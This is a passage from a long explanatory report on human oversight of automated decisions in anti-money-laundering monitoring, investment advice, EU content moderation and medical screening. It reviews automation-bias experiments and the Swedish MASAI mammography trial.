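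A bank can tell these two cases apart by having analysts read a large enough random sample of the alerts that the second program closed, as in other audits of unflagged cases. Banks also check the first program's threshold through "below-the-line" testing, reviewing activity that falls just short of triggering an alert.

Such audits need records. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators said that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report. This saves time on obvious false alarms, but a bank that stops recording its reasons will have less evidence for checking its analysts or training its software.

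Better monitoring can reduce the need to close alerts automatically. In 2023, Google said its AI had helped the bank HSBC find two to four times as much suspicious activity while producing over 60% fewer alerts. With fewer false alarms, analysts could review a larger share of the remaining alerts.

### Investment advice and discretionary management

In investment services, the client usually decides whether to act on advice. MiFID II, the EU's main law on these services, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about buying, selling or holding an investment. If the client ignores the recommendation, no trade takes place. In portfolio management, the client gives a firm a mandate to invest at its own discretion, so the firm keeps trading even if the client does nothing.

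MiFID II requires firms to assess suitability both when they manage a client's portfolio and when they give advice, even though the client can refuse the advice. In both cases, the firm must check that an investment suits the client's goals, knowledge, finances and ability to bear losses, and it remains responsible for that assessment if software carries it out. This makes sense because many people pay for advice because they can't judge investments themselves. They may accept a flawed recommendation because it sounds reasonable, whereas a radiologist who reviews an AI draft has the training to spot a mistake.

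Reporting rules differ between investment advice and portfolio management. A firm advising a retail client must normally provide a statement before the trade explaining why its recommendation suits the client. A firm managing a client's portfolio must send regular reports, and a warning if the portfolio's value falls by 10% within a reporting period. Unlike an advised client, who can question each trade, this client can only judge the results and withdraw the mandate.

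Many automated investment services, often called robo-advisers, manage clients' portfolios directly. The client answers questions about goals and risk, and the software chooses a mix of funds, then buys and sells to maintain that mix without asking again. The client makes one important decision at the start, often with less information than they would have about any later trade.

Copy trading platforms let clients reproduce another investor's trades. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, treats this as portfolio management if the platform copies the trades automatically under the client's mandate. If the client must approve each trade, the service is not portfolio management, though it may be investment advice. A client who approves every trade within seconds will end up with much the same investments as one whose trades are copied automatically, but the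 law treats only the first client as having chosen each investment.

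## Content moderation rules on flagging and removal

EU law limits when banks can let software alone refuse a loan, but it allows a social media platform's software to remove a post before any person looks at it. The platform must tell the user what part automation played, and it may not let software alone decide complaints. What users see therefore depends mostly on how the software sorts posts and on how many people complain.

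### One post and two thresholds

Suppose someone posts a photo of pills with the caption "message me for prices". A large platform typically handles it like this:

1. Software turns the photo into a hash, a short code that changes little if someone crops or recolours the image, and compares it with the hashes of banned files. If it finds a match, the platform removes the post.
2. If it finds no match, a classifier scores how likely the post is to break a rule, such as the one against selling drugs.
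3. If the score is above an upper threshold, the software removes the post.
4. If the score is between the upper threshold and a lower one, a moderator decides.
5. If the score is below the lower threshold, the post stays up unless somebody reports it.

A hash match repeats a decision someone made about an earlier copy of the file, and nobody asks why this user posted it. Matches can also be wrong. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 over files that matched known images of child sexual abuse. Manual review confirmed only 31 of those cases.

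Platforms rarely publish their thresholds, so the numbers in this example are invented. A million posts arrive in a day, and 10,000 of them break a rule.

| Score | Who decides | Posts | Break a rule | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | Software removes the post | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
| 0.60 to 0.95 | A moderator | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Below 0.60 | Nobody; the post stays up | 985,000 | 2,250 | 982,750 |

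Moderators see 1% of the posts. If they never make a mistake, the platform ends the day with 2,250 rule-breaking posts still up and 250 harmless ones removed.

Suppose the company halves its team, so that moderators can review only 5,000 posts. It could raise the lower threshold and leave up the less suspicious half of the middle band. If 1,000 of those posts break a rule, 3,250 rule-breaking posts stay up in total. Or it could lower the upper threshold and let software remove the more suspicious half. If 3,000 of those are harmless, the software wrongly removes 3,250 posts in total. The company could also keep both thresholds and let the backlog grow, as in the model of an overloaded queue. Users would see different posts in each case, even though the rule against selling drugs is the same.

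The platform must also choose whether posts stay visible while they wait for review. If they do, a slow queue favours the person selling pills. If they don't, a slow queue works like a removal, even for posts that a moderator would have approved.

### When ranking is the penalty

A platform can also leave a post up and show it to fewer people. Ranking software scores each post for each user, largely by predicting whether that user will respond to it, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. To demote a post, the platform might multiply its score by 0.2. A post that would have been fifth in a follower's feed might then be 200th, and few people scroll that far.

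A radiologist finishes the list on a normal day, but a feed never ends because new posts keep arriving above the old ones. Software that only sorts posts can therefore decide a post's outcome by ranking it low enough. Platforms can also demote posts that score too low for removal, so a user can lose most of their audience on weaker evidence than the platform would need to delete the post.

Users call it "shadow banning" when a platform demotes their posts without telling them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) treats demotion as a restriction that the platform must explain, but only if it demotes the post for being illegal or breaking its terms. If the software ranks the same post 200th because it predicts that nobody will be interested, the platform doesn't have to explain. The user can't easily tell which of these happened.

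### Reasons for everyone, a person for those who complain

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to send the affected user a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts content. The statement must identify the law or term of service the platform relied on. Where relevant, it must also disclose whether software found the content and whether software took part in the decision. The two answers can differ, since a moderator may decide to remove a post that software found. The duty doesn't cover spam and other deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

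Under Article 20, the user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. People whose reports a platform rejected can also complain. But if a post scores below the lower threshold and nobody reports it, the platform makes no decision that anyone can complain about.

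A human therefore reviews the decision only after the post is removed, and only if someone objects. By then the removal has already had its effect. For example, restoring a post that announces a protest does little good once the protest is over.

Even after a complaint, a person might not review the post. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the word "supervision" seems to allow staff to oversee the complaints system without examining each complaint. On that reading, software could remove a post and draft the rejection of the complaint while employees checked only a sample of the results. A 2026 European Parliament question, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, asked the European Commission how it enforces the ban on purely automated complaint decisions.

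### What the public figures show

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, it showed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. That average is a poor guide to social media because, according to Maynard, Google Shopping alone supplies the large majority of the statements, almost all of them about product listings.

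*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million database entries for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU with the platforms' own reports. Both cover the second half of 2025. The table shows the actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, and the sensitivity that each platform reported for its automated systems. YouTube's figures exclude advertisements.

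| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report | Reported sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | 52% |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | 73% |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 94% |
| X | None | 20.9 million | 99% |
| YouTube | 0.2 million | 30.0 million | 0.15% |

The two sources can also conflict on how often a person, rather than software, makes the decision. TikTok marked 91% of its database entries as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs that way, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had usually acted on the day the content appeared.

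Accuracy figures are even easier to misread. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content alongside its sensitivity of 0.15%. Both figures can be true if only about 1% of the content breaks a rule, because software that never removed anything would then be right 99% of the time. YouTube's sensitivity is so low that the company may be measuring something different from what other companies measure.

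Appeals give some idea of how often platforms are wrong. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in the law's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. This shows that the right to complain is worth having, but the 30% covers only decisions that users appealed. At the database's recent pace, two years would bring about 15 billion decisions, so users appealed very roughly 1% of them and won in about 0.3%. The overall error rate would be about 0.3% if everyone with a good case appealed and won, and about 30% if unappealed decisions were wrong as often as appealed ones.

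The platforms judged those appeals themselves. Users can also go to an independent settlement body, and in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. But they had reviewed only about 1,800 disputes, from users persistent enough to take the matter further. Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms can't or won't supply the content the Centre needs to review the decision. A ruling for the user may therefore reflect missing evidence rather than a proven mistake.

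The database isn't enough to answer the question either, because its entries describe each decision but don't include the post. It also contains nothing about posts that platforms left up. To estimate both kinds of error, independent reviewers would have to read random samples of removed posts and of posts that stayed up, separately for each language.

### AI in the moderator's place

Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme. Meta also said it would require a higher level of confidence from its software before removing a post, and would act on less serious violations only after somebody reported them. In the example above, these two changes amount to raising the upper threshold and switching off the classifier for some rules.

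By that May, Meta was also using large language models to screen out posts it was "highly confident" broke no rules, according to Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025). Meta said this let its reviewers concentrate on posts more likely to break the rules. ChestLink makes the same kind of decision when it reports a normal X-ray.

In March, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take on much of the work of outside contractors over the next few years. The company said it would introduce each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. Its reasons included sparing people from repeatedly reviewing graphic content and keeping up with scammers who change tactics. It also said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. In early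 tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

*Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, says that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta planned for the models to handle more than 90% of requests for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year, while Meta gave quality as its reason for the change.

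Older software left doubtful posts to human moderators. A classifier can now pass such a post to a language model, which removes it, and no moderator sees it unless the user appeals. The models learned from moderators' past decisions, so they may repeat those moderators' mistakes. As people review fewer posts, Meta will also have fewer human decisions to check the models against, unless it pays people to keep reviewing a sample.

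TikTok has cut moderators too. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers as TikTok and Meta turned to AI and moved some of the work elsewhere. By November, dismissed TikTok moderators were fighting the cuts, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

Some Meta employees object to the change. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that they told the Guardian the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't. Some teams had lost half their staff, and users found it harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake. Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

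Both accounts can be true. Suppose people make 100 mistakes per 1,000 decisions in every language, while AI makes 80 in English and 150 in other languages. If 90% of the decisions are about English content, AI averages 87 mistakes, 13% fewer than people, but users who write in other languages face 50% more mistakes than they did with human moderators. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* explains why such a difference would matter, arguing that Meta's past moderation failures in the Global South let online abuse turn quickly into persecution offline.

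Meta could answer this objection by publishing its results for each language. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ask for something similar in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They think the plan could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages, but they want Meta to share test results from different cultures and conflict zones and to accept independent oversight.

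Outside counts of wrongful removals are harder to interpret. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The increase fits the employees' account, but it could also mean that more people knew where to report a takedown. The totals also don't show whether AI or a person made each decision.

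### A medical photo that a reviewer confirmed

Meta says people will still play a key role in its most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Google already involved people in both kinds of decision in February 2021, when a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem. A nurse then asked the family to send photos for a doctor to review before a video consultation. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identifies the father only as Mark.

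Mark's phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers. The photos were new, so no hash list could have contained them, but Google also had a classifier for detecting new abuse images, and it flagged them. Under Google's procedure, a human moderator checks whether flagged photos meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Two days after taking the photos, Mark lost his account, including his email, contacts, years of family pictures and phone number. Google also reported him, and the police obtained a warrant for everything in the account.

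The reviewer saw the same photos as the classifier, without the nurse's request or the doctor's diagnosis. The reviewer may have judged the photos carefully, and the reporter, who also saw them, called the decision to flag them understandable because they were explicit. But a second check that relies on the same incomplete evidence adds little protection, even if the reviewer is independent.

Mark supplied the missing context in his appeal by explaining the infection, but Google refused to restore the account and did not say why. The police, who had access to the same account, concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google their report, and it refused again. A Google manager later said that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. They had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought must have been an innocent family moment.

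The same thing happened to a father in Houston a day later. A detective cleared him after seeing his messages to the paediatrician, but he never got his account back either. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor, suspects that refusing these users is easier for Google than working out which family photos are acceptable. The company also risks more by restoring an abuser's account than by closing an innocent parent's.

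Nobody outside Google knows how common such mistakes are. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, so an error rate of 1% would mean 2,700 people, few of whom would want to publicise the accusation. Google now reviews these appeals up to twice, and users can add information the second time. Mark had already sent Google a police report clearing him, but it didn't change the company's decision.

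## Laboratory experiments on people who decide with AI advice

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested the "lumberjack effect" by combining 18 experiments on people working with different degrees of automation. The name comes from the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". As Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, the idea is that more automation helps people more while it works and hurts them more when it fails. If that is right, people should cope worse when the failing software recommends an action than when it only directs their attention.

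### Taking over when automation fails

The 18 experiments measured different things, such as the time people took to find a fault or the accuracy of their decisions, so Onnasch's team compared rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far the two rankings agree. Each pair of systems counts as +1 if people did better with the more automated one, −1 if they did worse, and 0 if there was a tie. Tau is the total divided by the number of pairs, with a correction to the divisor for ties. Three systems make three pairs, so if more automation helped in two pairs and hurt in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or +.33.

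On average, tau was +.51 for routine performance and −.34 for performance after the automation had broken down and people had to do the task by hand. The rankings recorded only which differences were statistically significant, so tau shows the direction and consistency of the effect but not its size.

Six of the experiments compared systems on either side of the step from information analysis to action selection, and in those six, tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of what is happening, and they recommend keeping people involved in that choice wherever a breakdown would be serious. These findings are the most direct experimental support for a legal line between informing a person and proposing what to do.

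The evidence for the −.90 is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose these six experiments after the main analysis, and only two of the six had data on performance after a breakdown. Those two had taus of −.82 and −1, and Onnasch was an author of both. Of all 18 experiments, only nine had such data, and all but four of the 18 used students as participants.

A breakdown also differs from the errors that matter most in triage, because an operator knows when the software has stopped working. When a triage program fails to flag a scan that shows a cancer, the radiologist gets no sign that anything is wrong.

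### A dispute over nuclear plant operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the lumberjack effect among experts. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and their awareness of the situation improved.

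Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection was that the software guiding the crews through their procedures kept working when a valve in the simulated plant failed to close. One would expect working software to help with a broken valve. A proper test would require the software itself to stop working or give wrong instructions.

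Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of awareness, in which operators identified the important readings but did not report their values. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance during failures, and it may have had too few crews to detect a difference. Operators reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings little weight.

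Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). The objection about the valve seems strong enough that their experiment does not refute the effect, but there is still little evidence that the effect exists among experts. The slides for Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* list six studies with professionals or military personnel, two of them their own. None found that people handled failures worse with more automation, though some did not measure this.

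The slides also describe a problem for any rule based on degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six control-room scenarios by how automated they were, using records of how often and how long each automatic device was active. They could produce almost any ranking, depending on how they combined the records. Degrees of automation are easy to rank in an experiment that varies one feature of one program, but harder to rank in a hospital or bank, which runs many programs at once.

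Language models change the question of who the findings apply to. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that generative AI covers all four stages of a task, on any subject, for people with no training in it. Even the students in the older experiments had practised a specific task before anything went wrong.

### When highlighting fails

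In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) compared automation that failed to direct attention with automation that failed to act. They asked 192 people to keep aircraft from getting too close to each other in simulated air traffic control. One aid highlighted pairs of aircraft that were on course for a conflict or a near miss, and left the person to deal with them. Another resolved conflicts by itself. Some participants had both. The automation failed only once for each person, and the researchers recorded whether the person noticed.

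| What the participant had | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Resolution | – |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Resolution only | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

People missed a conflict far more often when the highlighting failed than when automatic resolution failed, even though highlighting is usually considered the safer aid because the person still makes every decision. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the highlights to know where to look. A person without highlights has to keep scanning the whole screen, so is more likely to notice a conflict that the software has not acted on.

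The result is consistent with the meta-analysis, which looked at breakdowns that people knew about. But it means that rule-makers can't assume software is harmless just because it only flags. Flags in the combined aid protected people when they kept working, because participants noticed a failure of automatic resolution about 24 seconds sooner if they also had working highlighting. In a radiology program whose marks and draft report come from the same analysis of the image, the two would probably tend to fail together, as in the third row of the table.

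### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers have found the same problem in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The AI had only failed to prompt them, whereas the false result in the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues was labelled "Normal". The mammography study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

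In the best-known experiment on wrong advice, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed the suggested grades came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the right grade, using the figures that Sánchez reports.

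| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The table does not show how radiologists graded the same images alone, so some of the gap may reflect help from correct suggestions or how hard the images were.

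*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes that comparison for brain scans on which AI had falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times. Each group made only 30 of these readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by false marks. A false mark may also be easier to dismiss than a wrong grade, because an expert can look at the spot and see that the artery is normal.

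Training in the use of AI has not removed the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

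Physicians who received the errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three cases without them, the physicians lost an average of about 23 points on each case with an error. But every physician had access to AI, so the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. As Sánchez notes, the trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect without eliminating it.

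Some of this is ordinary deference to advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to AI or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing a hospital's AI with a human expert would therefore not eliminate the problem.

### Staff who override the software and still follow its bias

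Lending and hiring staff in a European Commission experiment seemed far more independent than the radiologists. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people to play job and loan applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do.

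Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose which applicant to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how the applicants they chose had performed. About a third worked without AI. Another third had a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" model that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told the two groups with AI how their model treated gender and nationality.

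The professionals often ignored the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, partly because the researchers had trained the models on the same applicants.

The models still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women somewhat. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair model did not remove the nationality bias. Participants' own preferences affected their choices as much as they did without AI.

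Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That describes their individual choices better than the overall result. Suppose that 1,000 decision-makers each choose between a man and an equally good woman for a job. Without AI, 520 choose the woman. With a model that always recommends the man, 480 do. The model has shifted 40 jobs from women to men, but an auditor who checked only the override rate would miss this, because a rate of 48% looks like vigorous oversight.

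*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 2019 bail experiment by Green and Chen, who gave participants pretrial case files with or without a risk score. The scores did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions the scores widened the racial disparity. The participants were not judges, but the finding bears on Wisconsin's assumption that a person can consider a score without letting it determine the decision.

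### Equal accuracy with different errors

Recommendations can also change how much evidence people require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. It uses the hit rate, H, which is the share of true cases that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, which is the share of false ones. The function Z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve:

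Sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

Threshold: c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here, sensitivity means the ability to tell true cases from false ones, not just the share of true cases found. A higher c means the person requires more evidence before saying yes.

Suppose that two analysts each examine 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects. The numbers are invented.

| | Guilty suspects missed | Innocent suspects accused | Accuracy | d′ | c |
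|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious analyst | 30 | 10 | 80% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| Ready accuser | 10 | 30 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

Both analysts make 40 mistakes and are equally good at telling guilt from innocence. A company that compared only their accuracy would find no difference, but one is three times as likely as the other to accuse an innocent suspect.

Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles and asked them to judge whether a given theme linked some of 16 words. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some participants worked alone. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation by itself, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A "hypothesis-driven" group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

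Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Thresholds were 0.19 lower for people who got a recommendation than for people who worked alone, and 0.34 lower for those who also got an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group did not differ significantly from people working alone. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling true themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different.

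A lower threshold isn't always bad. In cancer screening, one missed cancer may matter as much as many needless recalls, so a hospital might want its radiologists to recall patients more readily. The problem is that the recommendations changed the threshold without anyone choosing to change it. The shifts were smaller than in the invented example, however, participants remained cautious in every group, and a word puzzle is very different from a criminal investigation.

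### Which remedies help

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. This approach resembles the earlier suggestion that an arbitrator record a provisional decision before reading the AI's draft. Deciding first can't help with cases that the AI doesn't flag and nobody opens.

It also takes time. In the word-puzzle experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who only got a recommendation. The reader in the earlier example can finish ten cases an hour and receives eight, so a safeguard that made each case take 25% longer would use up all the spare capacity, and the backlog would grow. An organisation may therefore have to reserve such a safeguard for its most serious or doubtful cases.

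*Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A mark on an X-ray meets this condition fairly well, because the radiologist can look at the marked spot. A list of the factors behind a risk score does not, because nobody can check whether a defendant will reoffend. Explanations may also describe the model inaccurately. Sánchez points out that many are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. In the word-puzzle experiment, the group given explanations moved furthest from the threshold of people working alone.

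A warning did not prevent the bias in the European Commission's experiment. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told people with the fair model that relying on it would not. Both groups relied on their models to the same extent. Everyone who used the generic model got the warning, so it may still have had some effect. The result suggests that the list of cautions Wisconsin attaches to each COMPAS score may not prevent bias either.

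In follow-up interviews, the professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so telling them to use their judgment might not change much if the company wanted them to follow the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

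Making corrections easier is a simpler measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. On many review screens, accepting a draft takes one click, but rejecting it requires a written reason. A company could ask for a short reason in both cases or in neither.

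Another approach gives people part of the problem and hides the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on questions where a model had low confidence, the kind a deferral system would pass to a person. Among participants who saw the model's suggestions, 77% adopted them when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. Participants who answered sub-questions without seeing the model's answers did not show the same sign of over-reliance.

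People who saw the suggestions rejected 39% of the wrong ones and 23% of the right ones. In the earlier model of review, d/f would be only 1.7 even if they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with the right one. Review would then reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than 37% of the time. The AI was wrong on 76 of these 122 questions (62%), so review might still have helped here. If people judged a much more accurate AI's answers no better, they would add more errors than they removed. They may well do better on easier questions, though, where a wrong answer is more obvious.

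### What artificial error rates leave out

Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions in 30% of cases after the first ten, and half of the cases in the trial with physicians contained deliberate errors. Researchers use such high error rates so that a session of an hour or two contains enough errors to study. Their results therefore don't measure the harm AI does in a clinic. If very experienced radiologists lost 37 percentage points of accuracy whenever a suggestion was wrong, as in the 2023 experiment, and the software was wrong on 1% of 10,000 mammograms, they would misread 37 more mammograms. Correct suggestions would offset this if they prevented errors in just 37 of the other 9,900 readings, provided that all errors were equally serious.

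That calculation assumes that people react to rare errors as they do to common ones, which is doubtful. Frequent errors could make participants suspicious, which would lead experiments to underestimate automation bias. People often miss a system's first failure and then get better at catching later ones. Experiments could also overestimate the bias if they give people no chance to learn where a system tends to fail. Researchers usually scatter errors at random, but someone who uses the same program for a year may learn that it struggles with, for example, images from one old scanner.

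An unrealistic mix of cases can distort the results as much as unrealistic errors can. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a test in which half the mammograms showed cancer. AI support raised the radiologists' specificity from 67% to 86% and lowered their sensitivity from 81% to 75%. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, where radiologists found cancer in about six women per 1,000, specificity was 98.5% with or without AI. AI may have raised specificity in the test because the radiologists were giving far more false alarms than they do in ordinary screening.

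The participants also had little at stake, because no patient went untreated after a wrong grade and no applicant lost a real job. Radiologists might take more care with a real patient, or less at the end of a long shift.

Studying rare errors directly would take far more readings than a laboratory can usually arrange. If software is wrong once in 1,000 cases, researchers need about 100,000 readings to see how people respond to 100 errors. Each of the 27 radiologists in the 2023 experiment would have needed to read about 3,700 mammograms instead of 50. Screening programmes and busy hospitals reach such numbers, but researchers can't plant errors in patients' results and may have to wait years to learn which results were wrong.

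## Trials in which AI sorted or settled real cases

Breast screening programmes handle enough mammograms to show how software performs on real patients when cancer is rare. Two trials, one in Sweden and one in Spain, used the same version of Transpara, a ScreenPoint Medical program that scores each exam from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. In the Swedish trial, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the exam, while the Spanish trial tested a strategy in which nobody reads exams with low scores.

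### One reader or two in Sweden

The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI group's exams were handled:

| Risk score | Radiologists who read the exam | Marks on suspicious spots |
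|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

Radiologists could see every exam's score. They read the images first without the marks and then with them. They had instructions to recall any woman whose score was in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, which was almost the same size. The number of false alarms barely differed (772 against 765).

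A screening programme can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group.

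Interval cancers occurred in 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group, a 12% reduction small enough to be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI group narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the reduction as established, which the data don't support.

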